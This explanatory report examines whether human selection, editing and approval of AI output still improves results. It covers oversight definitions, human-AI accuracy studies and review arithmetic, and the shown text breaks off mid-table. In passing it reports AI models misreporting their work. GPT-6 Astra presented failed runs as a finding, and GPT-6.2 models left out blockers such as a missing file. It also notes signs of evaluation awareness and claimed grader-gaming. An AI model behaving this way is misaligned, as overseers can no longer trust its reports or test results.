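# Human selection and editing of AI output: whether it still improves results, and how the human share of decisions is measured

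## What human curation of AI output is, and why it became standard advice

Human curation of AI output means that a person selects, edits or approves what an AI system has produced before anyone uses it. Companies that sell these systems and several governments recommend it, usually under the name "human in the loop". The advice took shape when the systems were much worse than they are now, which raises the questions of whether a person's review still improves the result and what share of the decisions people still make.

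In an early, well-documented case of human curation, the Guardian ran a "robot-written" opinion column in September 2020. The robot was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model (a program that continues whatever text it is given). *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how the column was made. Liam Porr, a computer science student, asked the model for 500 simple words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. He generated eight articles because the quality of GPT-3's output varied, and the Guardian US opinion editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the "most thought-provoking" parts into one. People shared the column more than 46,000 times.

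Some readers objected that the editing made it impossible to judge how much of the writing was GPT-3's. They had a point, because nobody outside the paper could tell whether a good column was due to the model's writing or an editor's choices. Fontanella-Khan replied that the paper treats human writers the same way, and that running just one of the eight drafts "would have been fine", though the Guardian did not test this.

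### Selecting, editing, approving

Fontanella-Khan did three separate things to those drafts, and the word "curation" covers all of them.

Selecting means choosing among several outputs, or parts of them, so the result can't be better than the best material available. Editing changes the output itself. Porr said on a California Magazine podcast, as Laura Smith reported there, that the column's content all came from GPT-3 "but not verbatim". Editing can make a text better than the best draft, but it can also make a good draft worse. Approving means accepting or rejecting a finished output without changing it, so an approver who accepts everything only adds a delay.

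Everyday uses tend to involve only some of these. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten slogans and takes the fourth is selecting. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025) reports that at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the model Claude drafts legal memos, and junior lawyers check the facts, edit the text and stay responsible for its accuracy. These lawyers edit and approve, but they don't choose among several drafts. A programmer who clicks "allow" each time a coding agent wants to run a command is only approving.

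### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The loop in these phrases is a control loop, and the phrases are older than most of AI. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to military engineering of the 1950s. The first distinct use they found in print is in a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory. The engineers were working on missile fire control and treated the human as a component. Birmingham and Taylor, whose 1954 paper shaped this approach, wanted the operator's task to be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier", and wanted machinery to replace the operator wherever feasible. Today, by contrast, the phrase is used to reassure people. Anderson and Fort collected around ten meanings it has had since the 1950s.

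The debate about autonomous weapons produced the plainest definitions of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and delivers force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts without any human input. The organisation sensibly added that an on-the-loop weapon is effectively out of the loop if supervision is very limited.

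Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, put the same distinction in causal terms. A person in the loop is a "gate", without whose contribution the process yields no effective output. A person on the loop is a "switch", able to stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the person does nothing and the output waits, they are in the loop, even if their mandatory sign-off has become routine. If the output takes effect anyway, they are at most on the loop. One machine can combine both arrangements, as in Baum and Laux's imagined car, which needs its driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route unless the driver objects.

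By this test, curation always puts a person in the loop, because people select, edit and approve output before it is used. Someone who reads an agent's logs every Friday is on the loop, regardless of how the product is marketed.

The labels are still confusing because official definitions differ. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, reports that the Commission's expert group defined human in the loop in 2019 as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". In Baum and Laux's terms, that capability is a switch. If a bank's staff could stop any automated decision but did not have to look at any, they would be in the loop under the European definition and on the loop under the causal one. It is therefore worth checking which definition a company is using when it reports that it keeps a human in the loop.

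### The three conditions a test has to compare

A firm that wants to know whether its reviewers improve results needs three measurements on the same task: the person alone, the AI alone (output used as generated, with no selection or editing), and both together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled only experiments with all three measurements, and used "synergy" only for a combination that outperforms the better of the two working alone.

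In an illustrative experiment, people saw an AI prediction and then made the final decision. The participant pool, the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together | Change against person alone | Change against better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

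The hotel-review system would have done better without people, even though it showed the larger gain over the person alone. Beating the person alone is a weak result because a strong enough AI will produce it even when the person makes things worse.

Most research on people working with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) still compares their results only with those of people working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 results, of which only 171 included a measurement of the AI alone. Across all 1,955, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller set may differ from the rest in other ways, and the results vary too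 widely for either average to predict much about a particular office.

Synergy is also a slightly different question from whether curation helps. If a person scores 80 alone, an AI scores 50 alone and the two together score 70, curation has improved the AI's output by 20 points, but there is no synergy because the person would have done better alone. An organisation might still choose the combination because it is faster or cheaper. When the AI is better than the person, the two questions become the same, since both depend on whether review raises or lowers accuracy compared with the AI alone.

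Some studies of AI output don't test human curation. Kahn describes a study by business professors at New York University and Emory University that compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, made by experts and then edited by AI, and made entirely by AI. The advertisements made entirely by AI did best, raising clickthrough by 19%. Kahn pointed out that the professors had not tested AI advertisements edited by human experts, which is what the usual advice recommends.

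### The argument for curation

Advocates rarely spell the argument out. It seems to rest on four premises:

1. AI output varies from one attempt to the next, and some of it contains errors.
2. People can recognise good work more cheaply than they can produce it.
3. Their corrections do more good than harm.
4. Somebody has to answer for the result.

How much the variation between outputs matters depends on how good the system is. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, it reported reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics and worse results on technical ones. Picking from a few attempts was then an obvious way to get better results with little effort. If nineteen drafts in twenty are good, a reader gains much less from comparing them, though the twentieth may still cause serious problems.

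It is plausible that people can recognize good output with little effort when it is a 500-word column. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) dispute this for agents, meaning systems that carry out many steps with little direct human involvement, in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, so people fall back on shortcuts. In studies they cite, users took fluent prose or the mere presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Better systems make fewer errors, but their more fluent writing probably makes the remaining ones harder to notice.

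How hard it is to check AI output also depends on what is being checked. Chris Kercher, a Quinn Emanuel litigator, told Kahn that Claude Opus 3 "writes better than most of my associates". Associates check its drafts, but even a weaker writer can look up whether a cited case exists. It is harder to assess whether an argument will persuade a particular judge, and Kercher credits the firm's most experienced lawyers with that skill.

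As AI improves, the premise most likely to fail is that human corrections help more than they hurt, because it depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. More than 95% of the systems studied left the final decision to the human. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the algorithm overall are also worse at telling when to overrule it. This hypothesis fits the hotel review and bird examples. In *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), the news site Axios also said that keeping a human in the loop assumes people decide better than AI, "which isn't always true".

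Somebody must answer for AI output however good the system is, because even a flawless model cannot be sued or dismissed. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* held that "it is a human who must take ultimate responsibility" for published text, and the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* requires agencies to assign human accountability for decisions that result from agents. But this premise supports less than people often infer from it, because a person can be accountable for work they have not read, as a newspaper's publisher is. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, accepts this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which states that humans "must remain accountable" although continuous oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Accountability requires a named person, but whether that person should read every output depends on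 the other premises or on the law.

### From hand-picked samples to agents

Curation began as a way to show what language models could do. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented GPT-2 through a handful of samples. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had chosen them by hand and were "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking". The best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, is labelled "machine-written, 10 tries" in an archived copy, which presumably means that someone kept one completion out of ten.

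GPT-3 needed less help. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, the introduction to a bound collection of blog posts by the writer Janus, describes the model producing respectable poems "with relatively small amounts of curation". Researchers have since used poems to test what human selection adds. But in a reply to the Guardian column, Albert Fox Cahn called GPT-3 "useless without human inputs and edits". OpenAI gave people who published with the model stock wording in which the author declares having "reviewed, edited, and revised" the draft. Selection began as a way to present demonstrations, and within two years review was one of the conditions of publication.

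Much of that advice is still current. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends that people review outputs before use "wherever possible", and OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises ChatGPT users to keep a human in the loop for important work.

Agents made human curation harder because they act as well as write. One early solution was to have them stop at chosen points. Operator, an OpenAI agent that Axios described in 2025, booked restaurants and bought concert tickets by itself but handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Other agents ask permission as they go, which Mitchell and colleagues report leads to "approval fatigue", where users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Official guidance has begun to shift, and the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* gives the on-the-loop model as an example of suitable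 oversight. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that almost all the practitioners interviewed agreed that in-the-loop oversight is the current default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop oversight. One interviewee from the energy industry described building up confidence first and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human".

In 2019, OpenAI's staff chose one story about unicorns to publish from ten attempts. The 2026 meta-analysis left much more of the selection to AI. AI agents screened 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check.

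### What "best practice" can mean

People who call human review best practice may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

It can mean that review gives the best results, a claim that the three conditions above can show to be false for a given task and system. It can also mean that the law requires a person. An interviewee from defence surveillance in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works under national law that makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, and greater accuracy would not change that. Or it can mean that this is how a profession behaves. Fontanella-Khan edited GPT-3 because editing is what editors normally do. Even if readers had been found to prefer the raw drafts, the Guardian probably would not have printed copy that no editor had read.

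## What current models still get wrong when nobody checks their work

A reviewer's value depends first on how good the output is without review. In tests from the autumn of 2026, the strongest models fell short of a professional standard on open-ended office work, although they rarely get easy questions wrong.

### Office work, graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing what Epoch would look for in an employee's work. The score is the share of those items the output meets, and at 100% Epoch could hand the task over to the model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's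 GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues call 65% "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of those outputs if a human had submitted them. The figure also doesn't mean that two thirds of the work is done, since the models may have met mostly the easier items. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set the token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) too low when it ran a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

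Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two newest, and again graded the work by hand. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

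The "no model on any task" result is narrower than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the ones that remain. The result also reflects the standard of a single research organisation, and other employers may have lower standards.

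Epoch compared models with employees but did not measure how good a model's draft becomes after an employee fixes it. However, the employees are clearly better than the models at these tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people are better than the AI, the two together tend to outperform the person alone.

### Letting the model choose

Hong also found that the models ranked their own output above better human work. A firm could save reviewers' time by generating ten drafts and having a model pick one, but only if the model's ranking follows quality. A model that favours its own work will pick its own chart over an employee's better one, and generating more drafts won't fix that.

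A model choosing among ten of its own drafts can't undervalue human work, but the same weakness may still lead it to choose badly. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a graph too crammed with information to communicate well. If it did so because it doesn't treat clutter as a fault, it would probably also choose a cluttered graph from a set of ten. A human selector is useful partly because people and models tend to miss different faults.

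The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, not a measurement. If it is right, it would be a serious problem for anyone planning to have one model approve another's work, even if the judge is another company's model.

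### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Epoch's tasks are hard. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), instead uses questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team built 136 families of four closely related prompts (544 in all) and ran 18 models six times on each prompt, without search or other tools.

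The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on Kelly and colleagues' main measure, the probability that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. If a model got *c* of its six runs right on a prompt, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), and the family's score is the product of these chances over its four prompts. A single failed run in six cuts a prompt's score to 5/15, or one third, and lowers the family's score in proportion.

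| Model, at its highest tested effort | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The single-try column is the relevant one for someone who asks one question and uses the answer. The stricter column matters to a firm that runs a model on batches of similar small jobs without checking the output. If the jobs were like these questions, about one in seven batches of sixteen would contain an error even with a top-five model. With the small, cheap models at the bottom of the table, most batches would contain one.

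If errors were random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97 to the sixteenth power). The top five did far better, so their errors must be concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right. Running a job twice and comparing the answers can therefore expose occasional errors, but not one that the model repeats every time, such as miscounting the mugs.

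Models from different companies tend to fail on the same prompts, so asking a second company's model helps less than it would if their failures were unrelated. In prompt families where at least three models failed, the hardest prompt accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average, compared with 43% if each model's failures had landed on a random prompt. On one spatial puzzle, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

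These figures aren't error rates for everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a test panel had failed it. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after they had finished collecting prompts. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the top models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether a person could get sixteen in a row right.

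### Guesses and missing obstacles

Models also answer questions when they don't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures this with a factual-knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the model's wrong answers divided by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those where it admitted not knowing. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

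In September, Artificial Analysis reported that this rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. The rate has since risen to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). For other companies' models, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

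The practical effect of this rate depends on how much the model knows. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it gives wrong answers to 29.5 of the other 50, and 37% of all the answers it gives are wrong. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives two wrong answers, and less than 4% of its answers are wrong. The second model is much safer to use without review, even though both know the same amount.

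An agent's account of its own work can also mislead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, discusses this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. A business that uses the models through other software can't assume it has the same protection.

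OpenAI published this result against its own commercial interest, which is a reason to believe it. But behaviour outside the tests could be worse. The system card also reported that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully during the test than at work.

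### Time horizons

The best evidence that models need less supervision than this suggests comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR has skilled people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's difficulty by how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. Growth has sped up from the doubling times ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, which were about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.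 On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat skilled humans.

By definition, though, a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its 27-hour tasks. The tasks it can do reliably are much shorter. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work, so that its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5 to the power *t*/27. It would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes. Real tasks differ in more than length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed only 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October.

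A model that succeeds half the time can still be very valuable if its failures are easy to detect. A programmer whose automatic tests reliably catch bad code can discard failed attempts and try again without anyone reading them. METR's longest horizons come from tasks like this, where the answer can be checked. Most office work has no such test, so when a model succeeds half the time, the user can't tell which results are wrong.

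METR's update also covered tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing between drafts takes the same kind of judgement, so this result is a further reason not to leave that choice to a model. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results may soon be out of date.

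### Which failures a reviewer could see

People are well placed to catch models' errors about images. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and the question types that people found easiest tended to be hardest for models (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). People did best on vision questions, where models did worst, but the reverse was true of logical deduction, so a reviewer who disagrees with a leading model about a simple deduction is quite likely to be wrong.

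Even visible errors take some effort to find. In 40% of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. To notice that a count of twelve should be thirteen, a reviewer has to open the picture and count. Experimenters have directly tested how often real reviewers make that kind of check.

A model's tone doesn't reliably show whether its answer is wrong. Responses from Anthropic's models included doubt or alternatives in 39% of their failures, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers, so even the hedging in Anthropic's responses may not indicate a mistake. A guessed date or citation looks the same as one recalled from training data, so a reviewer has to look it up.

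Omissions are even harder to catch, because someone reading an agent's report won't learn about a missing file unless they also check the log or the folder. In Epoch's pilot experiment, the write-up presented an interesting finding, and a reviewer would have had to open the raw data to see that 22% of the runs were empty.

AI agents can also give professional advice that is correct but leaves out something the client needs to know. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work from a company that sells AI training data, a client called Anna, who had moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked whether to close its sale in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying if the sale was delayed past about the end of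 August 2027. A reviewer who checked every sentence of the answer would have found no errors. To notice the omission, they would have needed to know the rule and consider what could happen to the sale, which is most of the work of advising Anna.

Incomplete answers of this kind may be common. In the GDP.pdf test, models answer questions about long professional documents, and their answers are checked against experts' lists of everything a good answer needs. In the results Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, met every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks.

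The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, is more impressed than most of these testers. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and says its remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The miscounted objects and the guessing rates suggest that this claim is premature for current models in general. But if Mollick is right about where they are heading, reviewers will find less and less by proofreading, and will increasingly need the skill to do the work themselves.

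## When a reviewer helps: the arithmetic of checking and choosing

Reviewers miss some errors and introduce others by changing things that were right. As an AI system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to fix but can still introduce new ones. Below some error rate, they add more errors than they remove.

### The break-even error rate

Let *p* be the AI's error rate. Let *c* be the reviewer's catch rate, the fraction of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. Let *f* be the false-correction rate, the fraction of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer makes worse or rejects. The errors left after review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the good outputs the reviewer spoiled:

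error rate after review = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Review helps only if this is smaller than *p*, which means that the errors caught, *pc*, must outnumber the outputs spoiled, (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the break-even condition:

*p* > *f*/(*c* + *f*)

A reviewer who catches half of an AI's errors but spoils 5% of its good outputs lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more than 0.05/(0.50 + 0.05), or about 9.1%, of the time. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer misses 10 errors and spoils 4 good outputs in every 100, so the error rate falls to 14%. If a better model is wrong only 5% of the time, the same reviewer misses 2.5 errors and spoils 4.75 good outputs, so the error rate rises to 7.25%.

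Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't change this. Each round moves the error rate closer to 9.1%, whether it started above or below that. An error rate of 20% becomes 14% and then 11.3%, while 5% becomes 7.25% and then 8.3%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) uses the same calculation for language models that check their own answers over several rounds.

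The formula can be checked against any data that record answers both before and after review. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides such data for models that reviewed their own answers to school mathematics problems. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The table applies the formula to two cases from each paper.

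| Reviewer and task | AI's error rate | Catch rate | False-correction rate | Break-even | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, own mathematics answers | 6.4% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| Llama3-8B, own mathematics answers | 29.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 15.6% | 21.9% |
| Radiologists, knee scans | 19.8% | 66% | 20% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Endoscopists, bowel lesions | 27.1% | 42% | 5.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |

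The radiologists caught two thirds of the AI's errors but also overruled a fifth of its correct answers, so their results were worse than the AI's alone. The endoscopists caught far fewer errors but improved the results. The catch rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether review is worth having.

In four of the seven clinical studies, the doctors' final decisions were less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to stop correcting it. But their counts support the opposite explanation at least as well, that doctors overruled the AI too often. In three of these four studies, doctors overruled 16% to 20% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 5% to 11% in the three studies where the combination did best. Several of the studies used a simulated AI, so both explanations are tentative.

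Telling a reviewer to look harder may not help. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to find faults in its mathematics answers, its catch rate rose by only 3 points, to 47.9%, while its false-correction rate rose by 14 points, to 22.3%. By the formula, its accuracy after review would drop from 78% to 69%, below the 71% it scored without review.

The difference between noticing and correcting errors also matters, because *c* counts only errors corrected. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared a model reviewing its own work with a reviewer from another model family. Self-review flagged more of the errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for the other reviewer. It did little damage only because the revising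 model ignored most of the false rejections, whereas an obedient junior employee might act on them.

### Costs, and the reviewer's time

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled good output, as it might if the missed error reaches a customer and the spoiled output is only a draft to redo. Review now helps if 10*pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. For the reviewer above, the break-even error rate falls from 9.1% to just under 1%. With the model that is wrong 5% of the time, review still raises the number of errors, but it cuts their total harm by about 40%.

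If redoing a spoiled output takes an hour and a missed error wastes ten hours, reviewing that model's work saves about 12 minutes per output before subtracting the reviewer's time. The review is worth doing only if it takes less than about 12 minutes.

Rare errors can justify review if they are severe enough. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains an error and a reviewer spends five minutes on each output, catches half of the errors, and spoils 5% of the good outputs, losing an hour each time. Review then takes eight minutes per output on average and catches one error in every 2,000 outputs, so each catch takes about 267 hours of work. That would be absurd for an error in a slide deck but worthwhile for a fatal drug dose. The relevant catch rate is the one for severe errors, because a reviewer who fixes half of the typos and none of the doses can have a respectable overall *c* without preventing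 the harm that justified the review.

The calculation also treats the length of a review as fixed, whereas real reviewers decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search: the chance of finding an error that is there rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the worked example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it costs ten hours. Checking then pays only if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. (The model has no false corrections, which would push that threshold up.)

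Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts are wrong and 4 minutes when 2% are. If the reviewer follows this rule, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after review in both cases, because the shorter checks fully offset the better model's lower error rate. An office that upgrades its model and keeps sensible reviewers could therefore get its work faster but with as many errors as before.

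Someone who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that, to be 95% confident of this, the office would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors. In general, the number of error-free drafts needed is about three divided by the threshold, so the work with the most serious errors needs the longest audit.

### Choosing among drafts

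A person who picks one of ten drafts can't spoil any of them. With no ability to judge, the picker simply ends up with an average draft. The expected gain over an average draft is a product of three numbers:

gain = spread of quality × selector's correlation with true quality × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

The spread is the standard deviation of quality among the drafts, and the last number is how many standard deviations above average the best of *n* random draws tends to be. It is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula assumes that quality and the selector's scores both follow a bell curve. The top score among ten drafts tends to be 1.54 standard deviations above average, but only a fraction of that, equal to the correlation, is real quality, and the rest is the selector's error. A selector with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gets half the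 gain of a perfect one, however many drafts there are, as *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026) proves.

With a correlation of 0.5 and ten drafts, the gain is 0.77 if the spread is 1. If the drafts are more alike, with a spread of 0.3, the gain is only 0.23, and the person still has to read all ten. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as doubling the number of drafts to twenty, so better judgement helps more than extra drafts.

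In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as the selector by having it score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, which is the figure that matters for choosing. The overall figure was higher because it also reflected agreement about which prompts tended to get good answers. GPT-5 captured 21% of the possible gain, somewhat less than the 27% the formula predicts. It gave two answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons, so many of its choices were random.

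This was partly due to the method. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each separately, the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the 61% figure. GPT-5 is also now an old model.

If a model's correlation with true quality equals a person's, replacing the person as selector does not reduce quality. Keeping both can still help if they make different mistakes. If two selectors each have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are unrelated, averaging their scores gives a correlation of 0.63, which raises the gain from ten drafts from 0.77 to 0.97. The person then contributes 0.20 of that gain, compared with 0.77 when selecting alone. If the spread is 0.3, the person contributes 0.06. If the person and the model make the same mistakes, the person contributes nothing.

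A model may choose better drafts than a person well before its judgment is as good, because it can read far more of them. A model whose scores have only a 0.31 correlation with true quality, choosing from a hundred drafts, does as well as a person with a correlation of 0.5 choosing from ten. But this assumes that the bell curve holds among the very highest scores, where it is least reliable. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that as the number of drafts grows, the result depends more and more on the true quality of the few the selector rates highest. If the selector overrates those few, generating more drafts eventually makes its choice worse. The models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output, which is a reason to worry about this.

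A pass-or-fail check has a similar limit. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the chance of success is the chance that the checker accepts at least one draft, multiplied by the chance that an accepted draft is right. More drafts raise only the first chance. Suppose 10% of drafts are right, and the checker accepts 90% of right drafts and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 drafts, it accepts nine right ones and nine wrong ones, so the result can't be right more than half the time, however many drafts there are.

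### Dividing the cases

An organisation can let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and pass only the rest to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) worked out how confident the AI should be before it decides a fact-checking case alone, then tested the result.

Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements given a 90% probability were true, so following the AI on those statements would be right about 90% of the time. People were right less often than the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and more often in between. At 50%, where following the AI would be right half the time, people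 were right 62% of the time.

The best policy is then to automate every case outside that middle band. In a new experiment, this policy gave the right answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people decided every case after seeing the AI's estimate. Accuracy was almost the same (74.7%) when the people handling the middle band couldn't see the estimate, so nearly all of the gain came from dividing the cases between people and AI, rather than from having both work on the same case.

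Agarwal and colleagues then calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access, if people responded to its estimates the way they had responded to GPT-4o's.

| AI system | AI alone | People decide every case, with AI's estimate | Best split | Share of cases passed to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
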